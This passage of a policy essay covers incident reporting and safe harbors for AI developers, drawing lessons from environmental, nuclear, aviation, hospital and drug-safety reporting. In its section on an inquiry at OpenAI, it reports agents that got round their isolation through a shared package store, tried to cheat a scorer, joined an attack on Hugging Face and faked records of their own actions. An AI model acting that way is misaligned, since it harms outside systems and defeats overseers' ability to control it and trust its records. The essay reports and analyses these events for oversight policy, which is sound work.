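These results don't show that the Audit Policy made any factory cleaner, because managers who were already improving their factories may be the ones most willing to report to the EPA. This hardly matters for Toffel and Short's question, since a regulator deciding where to send its inspectors only needs to know which firms are improving. It matters more for anyone who wants to use a safe harbor, a rule that lowers or removes penalties for those who report promptly, to make a careless AI company careful. The 2008 results give little support for the hope that this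 would work.

In separate work, Short and Toffel found that regulators have to put substantial resources into enforcement before firms will take part in such programmes. The model predicts this, but the evidence is mixed. A different analysis of the Audit Policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose. Regulators also have to check which companies deserve the waiver. In 2022, 27 years after the policy began, the EPA's inspector general found the agency's controls on this screening inadequate, Kirkland reports in *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

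### Half a report

The model gives a company two options, silence and confession. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, found a third.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A federal order required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety regulator, but the company's first reports left out the dragging.

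Cruise staff also met California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The department said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had hoped the video would make the dragging clear without explanation, and did not mention it even when a poor internet connection interrupted the playback.

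Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of its size. The federal regulator imposed $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. Losing its permits did far more damage. The company withdrew its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, though competition and cost also contributed to that decision.

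Cruise was very unlikely to keep the secret, since the crash happened on a public street with witnesses and a camera on the car. Its omission is hard to explain as a calculation, and managers may not calculate well in the first days after a crash. The case suggests that an AI safe harbor should require more than a bare notice to earn the waiver, or companies will learn to send only that. The waiver should lapse when a company leaves out something important that it knew, but companies should have time to correct honest mistakes.

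Much of the pressure on Cruise came from its licence, because California could take its cars off the road within a month. An AI developer holds no comparable permit to train or test a model, so the penalty may be little more than a fine.

### Records that a jury could read

Lawsuits are probably the largest cost of reporting that a regulator can't waive. McGregor argued in June 2026 that fear of them keeps companies out of shared incident databases. To win damages in tort, the law of civil wrongs, a plaintiff has to show a harm, which an incident report describes in writing. In an American lawsuit, each side can also demand the other's relevant documents through discovery, so an engineer's frank account of what went wrong may become the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

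The legal danger had become much more concrete by then. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. McGregor observes that, instead of incident reports, many companies collect "incident analogues" such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

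McGregor advises companies to keep collecting incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements. This is practical advice for a company and might well make the product safer, but it is a poor substitute for reporting. An engineer who is told to block outgoing connections, but not what happened, may not know which other connections to worry about, and engineers at other companies learn nothing. The approach also offers less legal protection than it might seem to. American courts protect confidential communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still demand the logs.

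McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and add other kinds later. Governments have shared information about software flaws for decades, and companies generally see that this helps them. A record of harms, however, makes powerful companies easier to sue. H.R. 9333, the federal reporting bill introduced that month, fits this approach because it would begin with voluntary reporting.

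Starting with security is politically sensible, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But it would miss a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, and people hurt that way are the least likely to discover the cause themselves. If nothing else changes, a voluntary start would also have a problem with who volunteers and what they report, as the Audit Policy's docket and the 777 railroads that stayed out of confidential reporting suggest.

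Congress adopted a compromise in a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Nobody may use a company's report to the government as evidence in a lawsuit or obtain it through discovery. The same protection covers documents written solely to prepare the report, but plaintiffs can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails and sue over the incident itself. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could give the government a clear account without having it used against the company in a lawsuit, and victims would keep everything they would have had if the company had written nothing. The rule would not help much with McGregor's other worry, the internal analysis that engineers write for each other long before anyone thinks of telling the government.

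### What the White House has offered

The White House's Super Intelligence Force began with threats. When it demanded immediate disclosure in October, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action, as Stan reported. They named no penalty and announced no new way to find hidden incidents, so the warning did not formally raise s or p, though a company might still have worried about its government contracts.

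The administration was relying on the courts to impose the penalty. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes how the administration embraced legal liability as the way to enforce AI safety, and the coming fight over who pays. But experts doubted that American law covers agents that go rogue on their own, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main federal law against hacking, for instance, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so a developer that believed its test was sealed can argue that it had no such intent.

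In November the task force discussed incentives for reporting, though accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report, citing an administration spokesperson, that members met on 12 November and discussed how banks, energy firms, emergency services and other providers of critical infrastructure could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Separately, Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that these were possible approaches and that the task force had adopted no rule or legal protection.

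Emergent's post goes much further, reporting that officials urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that volunteer critical incidents, for 12 months and possibly longer, because the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent sells software for building apps, and its post attributes the news to an unnamed official. The post dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but elsewhere calls it "the Thursday meeting". Neither account of the Reuters story mentions a 12-month limit on liability, so it would be rash to treat it as settled policy.

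Protecting the bank and protecting the developer would have quite different effects. A bank that an AI agent has attacked is mainly a victim. If it can report the attack without fear of a regulator's fine for weak security, more attacks will become known, including some that the agent's developer doesn't know about or would prefer to keep quiet. Protecting the bank therefore raises p for the developer, whereas protecting the developer lowers r, which achieves little while p is close to zero.

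The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about threats, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. It is better suited to a bank sharing the details of an attack than to a developer explaining why its own model malfunctioned. If it expired, though, the bank's lawyers would have a new reason to advise against sharing.

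Emergent calls the November advice a reversal of the October threats. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the two work together, because a reduced penalty won't persuade companies to report themselves unless they fear the full one. If the government made a mistake, it was offering the reduced penalty before establishing the full one.

### The case against immunity

Immunity for companies that report incidents could weaken their incentive to prevent them. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million to seal its test network and prevent an otherwise certain break-in. If the penalty for an unreported break-in is $10 million and the chance of detection is 30%, skipping the work and staying silent costs $3 million on average, so the developer pays for the seal. It also pays for the seal if the penalty for a reported break-in is $3 million. But if reporting brings complete immunity, the developer can save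 the $1 million, let the break-in happen and report it without penalty.

This objection is serious where the authorities can usually find out what happened, but much weaker where they can't. At a detection rate of one in 1,000, the expected penalty is $10,000, and the developer won't pay for the seal with or without immunity. A government that waives the penalty here loses very little deterrence and may learn something. The argument for immunity weakens as detection improves, which is a good reason to give any waiver an end date. Lawmakers can also exclude gross negligence, as aviation's protections for pilots do, and follow the EPA in collecting whatever the company saved by not complying.

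A company whose systems an agent has wrecked would have a separate objection to immunity from private lawsuits, which would leave it to pay for someone else's mistake. Waiving a fine takes nothing from the victim, because fines go to the government. Federal agencies could not grant this immunity by going easy on enforcement, an approach Emergent says officials advised, because the right to sue belongs to the victim and Congress would have to remove it.

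Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Clear liability would help victims and give developers a stronger reason to seal off their test environments, but it could also make developers less willing to report incidents, because a report might lead to prosecution. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by offering lighter criminal penalties to companies that report promptly and fully, while leaving civil liability unchanged.

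But a right to sue is of little use to someone who doesn't know what happened. If a developer reported only to a regulator, in confidence, the owner of a hacked server still wouldn't know about the hack. If the waiver required the developer to tell the people affected and repair the damage, as the EPA requires of polluters, more of them would have a remedy. But more would also have grounds to sue, and some developers would decide that the waiver wasn't worth having.

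## From report to correction

A waiver may persuade a company to report, but somebody still has to act on the report. In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, people have reported dangers, sometimes for years, while the organisations that could have removed those dangers did nothing.

### A stuck valve in Ohio

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. Pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators took the rising level to mean that the reactor had too much water and cut back the pumps that were adding more. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, one of the plant's shift supervisors recalls that "we were told to do it that way". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of the event, *Half-trip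 of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, an operator spotted the open valve after about 25 minutes and closed another valve to stop the leak. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, both investigated. Several people understood the danger. On 9 February 1978, Dunn warned a colleague at Babcock & Wilcox that operators had to keep the pumps at full flow until they could make up for the reactor's heat (*Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, 1978). One of the company's engineers wrote that at full power the same event might well have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raised much the same problem. But according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three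 Mile Island, nobody passed the correct instructions on to the companies that ran similar reactors.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at one of those reactors, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators saw the water level rise and cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for over two hours, and the core was severely damaged. Little radioactivity escaped, but the commission expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion. It concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone.

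People had noticed the first event, reported it, investigated it and correctly identified the mistake. The reporting system failed only at the last step, telling other plants, although a page of instructions might have been enough. The NRC could have ordered every plant to change its procedures, but it was focusing mostly on large pipe breaks, which were much less likely than small leaks.

### The flight before the crash

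The lesson from Davis-Besse had 18 months to reach Three Mile Island. At Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, there was one night.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that wrongly indicated the nose was too high. In response, software called MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, eventually switched off the motor that was moving the tail and completed the flight.

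The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. The entry did not mention the switches, or the stall warning that had shaken the control column for most of the flight. Mechanics worked on the logged faults, tested the aircraft and released it. The captain had also told the airline's reporting system that the automatic trim was running the wrong way, but nobody connected this with the repair before the aircraft took off again. The next morning it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the incomplete log entry among the contributing factors.

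The FAA failed next, although it had the information and the authority to act. On 7 November it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a similar fault. On 3 December its analysts estimated that without a software fix, the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public in December 2019.

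Arithmetic helps explain the decision. Fifteen crashes among about 4,800 aircraft, each flying for perhaps 30 years, would mean roughly a 1% chance that one of the 350 or so aircraft then in service would crash within three months. The FAA may have considered that tolerable while it waited for a permanent fix. But one of those few aircraft had already crashed, which should have made officials doubt an estimate that low. More reports from pilots might have helped them correct it, but the estimate they already had was alarming enough to justify grounding the aircraft.

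### The collision over the Potomac

At Reagan National airport in Washington, a helicopter route along the Potomac passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying too high collided there with an American Airlines jet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

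The NTSB's first count of earlier close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft found 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 a month (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The NTSB's chair at first said that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, according to FlightGlobal. The final analysis, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), attributes the monthly figure to an automated FAA system that looks for risky encounters in position data.

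The FAA already had this system, but its staff used it mainly to check whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter pilot who said an airliner was in sight could legally pass very close to it. The system generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The House Oversight Committee (2025) noted that the FAA's official list contained only 30 near midair collisions around the airport since 1987, seven of them involving helicopters.

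After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, close to where the later collision happened, controllers proposed moving the route. The Air Current reports that FAA managers refused, and that the tower's operations manager later explained that the military needed the route for national security. In 2022, controllers instead asked for warnings on the helicopter charts, including one at the site of the later collision. The FAA refused because chart "hotspots" were meant for hazards on the ground.

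Much of the information also never reached the people flying the helicopters. Airliners near the airport received about 15 automatic instructions a month to avoid another aircraft, often a helicopter, but the FAA had no regular way of telling the helicopter's operator. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the Army's safety system had no record of any near misses in the area, although 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once. Price also found that some FAA staff feared retaliation if they raised safety problems.

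The NTSB voted on its conclusions in January 2026. Its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA first among the causes, for placing the route so near the runway approach and for failing to review the data or act on recommendations. It also cites the air traffic system's reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, and failures by the helicopter crew, the tower and the Army.

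Controllers had been asking the FAA on and off for more than a decade to remove that stretch of the route from its charts. The FAA both regulates air traffic and runs it, so admitting that the route was dangerous meant admitting its own mistake. After the crash, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on 11 March 2025, and the FAA removed the stretch three days later.

### Hospitals and their filing cabinets

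Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation in the early 2000s. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that they copied the wrong part and that they "collect too much and do too little". Advocates had hoped that reports would work like the discovery of a defective orange wire in an aircraft, which prompts airlines everywhere to check the same wire. Airlines could do this because they had people whose job was to investigate a report and follow it through, but most hospitals had built only the forms and the database.

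England's national reporting system had received 1.7 million reports, and about a fifth of them were about falls. A hospital learns very little from another report of an ordinary fall, but someone still has to process it. Macrae proposes that staff concentrate on serious, unusual or surprising events, and send their reports to a safety team that answers to the board. This matters because a nurse who reports to a line manager may be reporting to the person responsible for the problem.

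Later evidence suggests that more reports did not solve this. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* puts the total number of reports in England at over four million and notes a lack of evidence that care had become safer. *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed the research and found little evidence that reporting was better than other methods at finding hazards. Reporting helped hospitals improve some procedures, but there was little sign that this improved results for patients.

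This doesn't prove that the reports were useless, since a hospital's death rate depends on many other things and few studies could have detected a modest benefit. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 reports from family doctors and similar services, argued that targeted reporting could still teach useful lessons. But that also requires someone to read the reports closely, which most hospitals didn't do.

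### What an independent investigator adds

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress separated it completely in a 1974 law, reasoning that investigators might have to criticise the department. The Washington collision shows why this separation matters, because an inquiry run by the FAA would have had to conclude that the FAA was the main cause.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site uninvited, take wreckage, copy records and subpoena evidence. Airlines, manufacturers and unions lend them engineers to help establish the facts, an arrangement the NTSB calls the party system. The parties cannot send lawyers or insurers, and only the NTSB's staff and board interpret the facts.

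The law also bars anyone from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so its investigators can write about causes without deciding who is liable. Courts may still admit the investigators' factual reports, though not the board's conclusions, and victims can still sue over the crash. An AI law could give investigators' conclusions the same protection, much as the 2022 cyber-incident law protects companies' own reports.

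The NTSB can only recommend changes, not order them. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to the department in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Even so, the NTSB has said that recipients carry out more than 80% of its recommendations. Refusals can be dangerous, though. For years the NTSB had wanted more aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions. In November 2024 the FAA rejected one such recommendation, which concerned small passenger flights, because it considered the existing rules adequate. The midair collision over the Potomac River happened two months later. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), such equipment could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, instead of the roughly 20 seconds they had.

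Giving the NTSB enforcement powers would make it a regulator, and it would then have to investigate the effects of its own orders. Its reports would also directly affect companies' legal duties, so companies would contest them. The duty to reply is a reasonable compromise, because someone has to sign any refusal and the public can read it after a later crash.

England decided to copy this model for hospitals, and its independent investigator started work in 2017. In 2025 the government announced plans to move the investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. The move may save money, but the investigator would find it harder to criticise the regulator.

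### The nuclear operators' own institute

After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up its own investigator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in December 1979. It sends teams of experienced staff, many borrowed from other plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It also analyses events at one plant and tells the others what to change, which nobody did after Davis-Besse.

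INPO can't shut a plant, but it can put pressure on the company that runs it. It grades each plant and discusses the results with the chief executives of all the operators together, so a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account. The NRC adds to the pressure because it can close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then helped to force out the company's top managers.

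INPO's members cooperate partly because they do not compete much for customers and partly because they fear that a meltdown at one member's plant could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The drawback is that INPO's plant reports are confidential. When a public interest group tried to obtain INPO documents from the NRC, a federal appeals court decided in 1992 that the agency could withhold them.

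The nearest equivalent to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for channels that get timely, usable information to the right people. That would cover part of what INPO does, but the forum does not inspect its members or grade them in front of each other, and no regulator like the NRC backs it. AI companies also compete directly for customers, so an inspector borrowed from a rival would be much less welcome than one borrowed from a distant power station.

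### A board without a statute

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with members from government and industry. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft, which had promised to cooperate, accepted the findings.

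The board's design resembled the NTSB's, but it existed only by executive order. It had no subpoena power, so it could investigate only with the cooperation of the companies involved. Its members had other jobs, some at firms that competed with those under review. Under the order, its first review was supposed to cover the SolarWinds hack, a huge breach of government networks that came to light in 2020, but the board examined a different security flaw instead and never produced a full review of SolarWinds. The Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and let it demand evidence, but Congress did not.

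In January 2025, around the new administration's first full day in office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies, and its inquiry stopped. The dismissals required neither a successful company lawsuit against the board nor a vote in Congress.

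A statute protects an investigation board better, but not completely. By law, a president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. The investigation of the Washington collision continued because the NTSB still had its staff, budget, legal powers and other members. An AI investigation board created by the White House task force could disappear as quickly as the cyber board did.

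### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. This was the first substantial outside inquiry into a serious AI incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings.

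OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at some length. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. The last time, it gave them a much fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

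They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating through an improvised message board in a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. The inquiry also found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes it detected were small and obvious tests, but they mean that investigators have to check whether an AI system has altered its own records, which air crash investigators don't normally have to do with an aircraft.

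The main limits came from the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI staff told the investigators that the models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the earlier incidents were out of scope. Those incidents might be AI's version of Davis-Besse, so an investigator with the NTSB's powers would want to know who had noticed them before July and what they did about them.

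OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, because an airline cannot refuse to let it in.

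OpenAI also conducted its own inquiry. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its main findings. According to Forlini, one of those findings was that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, which fits the dates better than the delay of several weeks in Wheatley's account. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. An outsider therefore investigated the agents, but OpenAI made the final judgment about its own safeguards.

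### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In October and November 2026, both companies gave outsiders a more permanent role. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

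OpenAI spread the work more widely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from mid-November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements solve some of the problems with a six-day visit. An evaluator who is already in the building can learn which systems keep the logs and whom to ask, and might notice a May message board that same month.

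The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however. Bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them. The NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants are in a similar position. METR's staff work for a non-profit, and Anthropic has granted their access voluntarily. If they found a fault that Anthropic preferred not to correct, they could publish a report, but no agency would have to read it. They may also become reluctant to criticise people they have come to know, a familiar risk with all resident inspectors.

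### Preserved evidence and compulsory inquiries

GovAI would replace most of this goodwill with duties. Its September 2026 brief recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must keep, so that investigators have the logs they need. Developers would also have to make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would trigger an independent investigation, which even the European rules do not currently require. Afterwards the developer would have to write a plan to correct the fault, someone would check that it had done so, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

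The follow-up is the most valuable part, because the FAA had many warnings about the Potomac and no deadline for dealing with them. Lawmakers could add the NTSB's rule on written replies, so that a developer or regulator that rejected a recommendation would have to explain why within 90 days.

METR has also asked companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. Failing that, the commenter suggested, the law should require companies to submit to an inquiry after a sufficiently severe incident.

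Compulsory inquiries would quickly run short of people. METR's team had three members, and METR now has commitments inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Hiring external auditors by the White House's deadline will draw on the same small group. The NTSB has about 400 staff to cover all kinds of transport. Investigators can delegate some reading to AI, as METR's team had to, but the team found its AI assistants often unreliable and could not check everything. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, although Greenblatt (2026) estimates that this model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A public body could start by investigating two or three incidents a year and borrowing engineers from the companies under something like the party system.

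Trade secrets are a more awkward problem, because the evidence about an AI agent's motives is often material that rivals would like to see. METR's team quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. Paraphrases are usually good enough for the public, but they are a poor basis for another laboratory's safety work. Aviation partly solves this problem. Manufacturers must show the NTSB their secrets, and the NTSB may publish them if safety requires it, so the investigator makes the decision that OpenAI made in its own case.

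Security poses a similar difficulty. A full account of how agents broke into a company would also be a guide for the next attacker, and a team holding such accounts from several laboratories would be an attractive target for spies. Computer security researchers commonly wait until a flaw is fixed before describing it. An investigation board could do the same and keep the most dangerous details in a restricted annex, though companies would be tempted to claim that embarrassing details were dangerous.

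Finally, the model may become unavailable before the inquiry ends. OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted the main model behind the attack, so METR's team could read its transcripts but could not run it again under different conditions. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant that nobody could test whether it would have done something worse. That question was outside the inquiry's scope anyway. A rule could require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators run it in a properly sealed environment.

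The NTSB took a year to investigate the Washington collision, and AI developers often replace their models sooner than that. But it issued its urgent recommendations in six weeks, well before it had determined the cause. Some lessons will also still apply after a model is replaced. OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store that did not isolate its users from one another, and agents running on a newer model could do the same until somebody changed the store.

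## What a count of reports can and cannot show

An investigator can learn a lot from one well-documented event. A regulator that receives thousands of reports also wants to know whether things are getting better or worse, and it is tempting to answer by counting them. But the number of reports depends on three quantities at once:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that people report

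Suppose the maker of a medical chatbot receives 100 complaints about wrong doses one year and 300 the next. The chatbot may have become three times as likely to give a wrong dose, three times as many people may be using it, or the company may have added a button for reporting problems, so that users now report 3% of the errors instead of 1%. The count alone doesn't show which of these happened, yet a regulator might want to withdraw the chatbot in the first case and congratulate the company in the last.

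Dividing the number of reports by a denominator, the amount of activity that could have led to harm, gives a rate and removes the effect of growing use. For example, reports of serious drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports rose four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions, so growing use can't explain most of the increase. But the rate doesn't show whether the drugs became more dangerous, the patients were sicker, or doctors became more willing to report.

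### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers must find the harm another way and check how much of it was reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that did this for drugs. In each study, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions among patients and compared what they found with the reports that doctors and others had sent in. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

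Even serious cases often go unreported. Hospital studies that looked separately at serious drug reactions found a median under-reporting rate of 95%, although some studies of general practice found a lower rate of 80%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. The reaction is hard to miss, but only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme.

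A multiplier that corrects for under-reporting in one field, or even for one drug, is no use for another, because reporting rates vary too much. At the median rate for drug reactions, each report stands for about 17 reactions. If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for fewer than six, and if 98% do, it stands for 50, so 100 reports could easily mean 600 reactions or 5,000. In aviation, an estimated 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA.

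The inspector general of the US health department (HHS) did a similar check on hospitals in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the records, then doctors examined 420 cases closely and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general's office asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had recorded the event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had recorded 40, giving a national estimate of 14%.

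The systems had recorded only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled the patient. The events they missed included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. The true reporting rate may be somewhat higher than 14%, because the hospitals were answering two years later and may have lost some records or preferred not to release them.

Hospital administrators thought staff had probably not realised there was anything to report in 62% of all the events, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. This, rather than fear of blame, was their main explanation. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 harms involving catheters. A hospital that ranked its dangers by the number of reports would have worked hard on falls and neglected catheters. The office interviewed administrators from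 34 hospitals. None of these hospitals had a list of events that staff must report, and the office recommended that federal agencies create one.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, gives a much higher figure than 14%, but the two are not directly comparable because the follow-up also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems. Even an event as obvious as a fall is not reliably reported everywhere. In September 2025 the same office found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that seriously injured Medicare residents and put them in hospital.

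### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators often lack good figures for how many people took a drug or how many reactions went unreported. They can still learn something by comparing reports about one drug with reports about all the others, usually with a measure called the proportional reporting ratio. This measure would work the same way for AI.

Imagine a shared database with 4,000 complaints about AI assistants, 200 of them about assistant A:

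| | Wrong medicine dose | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other assistants | 190 | 3,610 | 3,800 |

Wrong doses make up 30 of the 200 complaints about A, or 15%, and 190 of the 3,800 complaints about the other assistants, or 5%. The proportional reporting ratio is 15% divided by 5%, which is 3. By a common rule of thumb in drug safety, a ratio of two or more deserves a closer look if it is based on at least three reports and is unlikely to be due to chance.

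Under-reporting does not change the ratio if the reporting rate is the same for every product and type of problem. If users report only one problem in 20, for example, all four numbers in the table shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 3.

But the ratio does not prove that A gives more wrong doses per conversation. A's maker may sell it to nurses, who ask about doses all day, or a newspaper may have written about one of its errors and reminded readers of similar errors they had seen. The ratio also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with medicine. If A's maker fixed a billing fault and 100 of the other complaints disappeared, wrong doses would make up 30% of A's complaints and the ratio would double to 6, although A's medical advice had not changed. And if every assistant gave wrong doses equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1, even if they harmed many patients.

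A high ratio is therefore a good reason to read the 30 complaints and test the assistant, but not to fine anyone.

### Finding a group that suffers more harm

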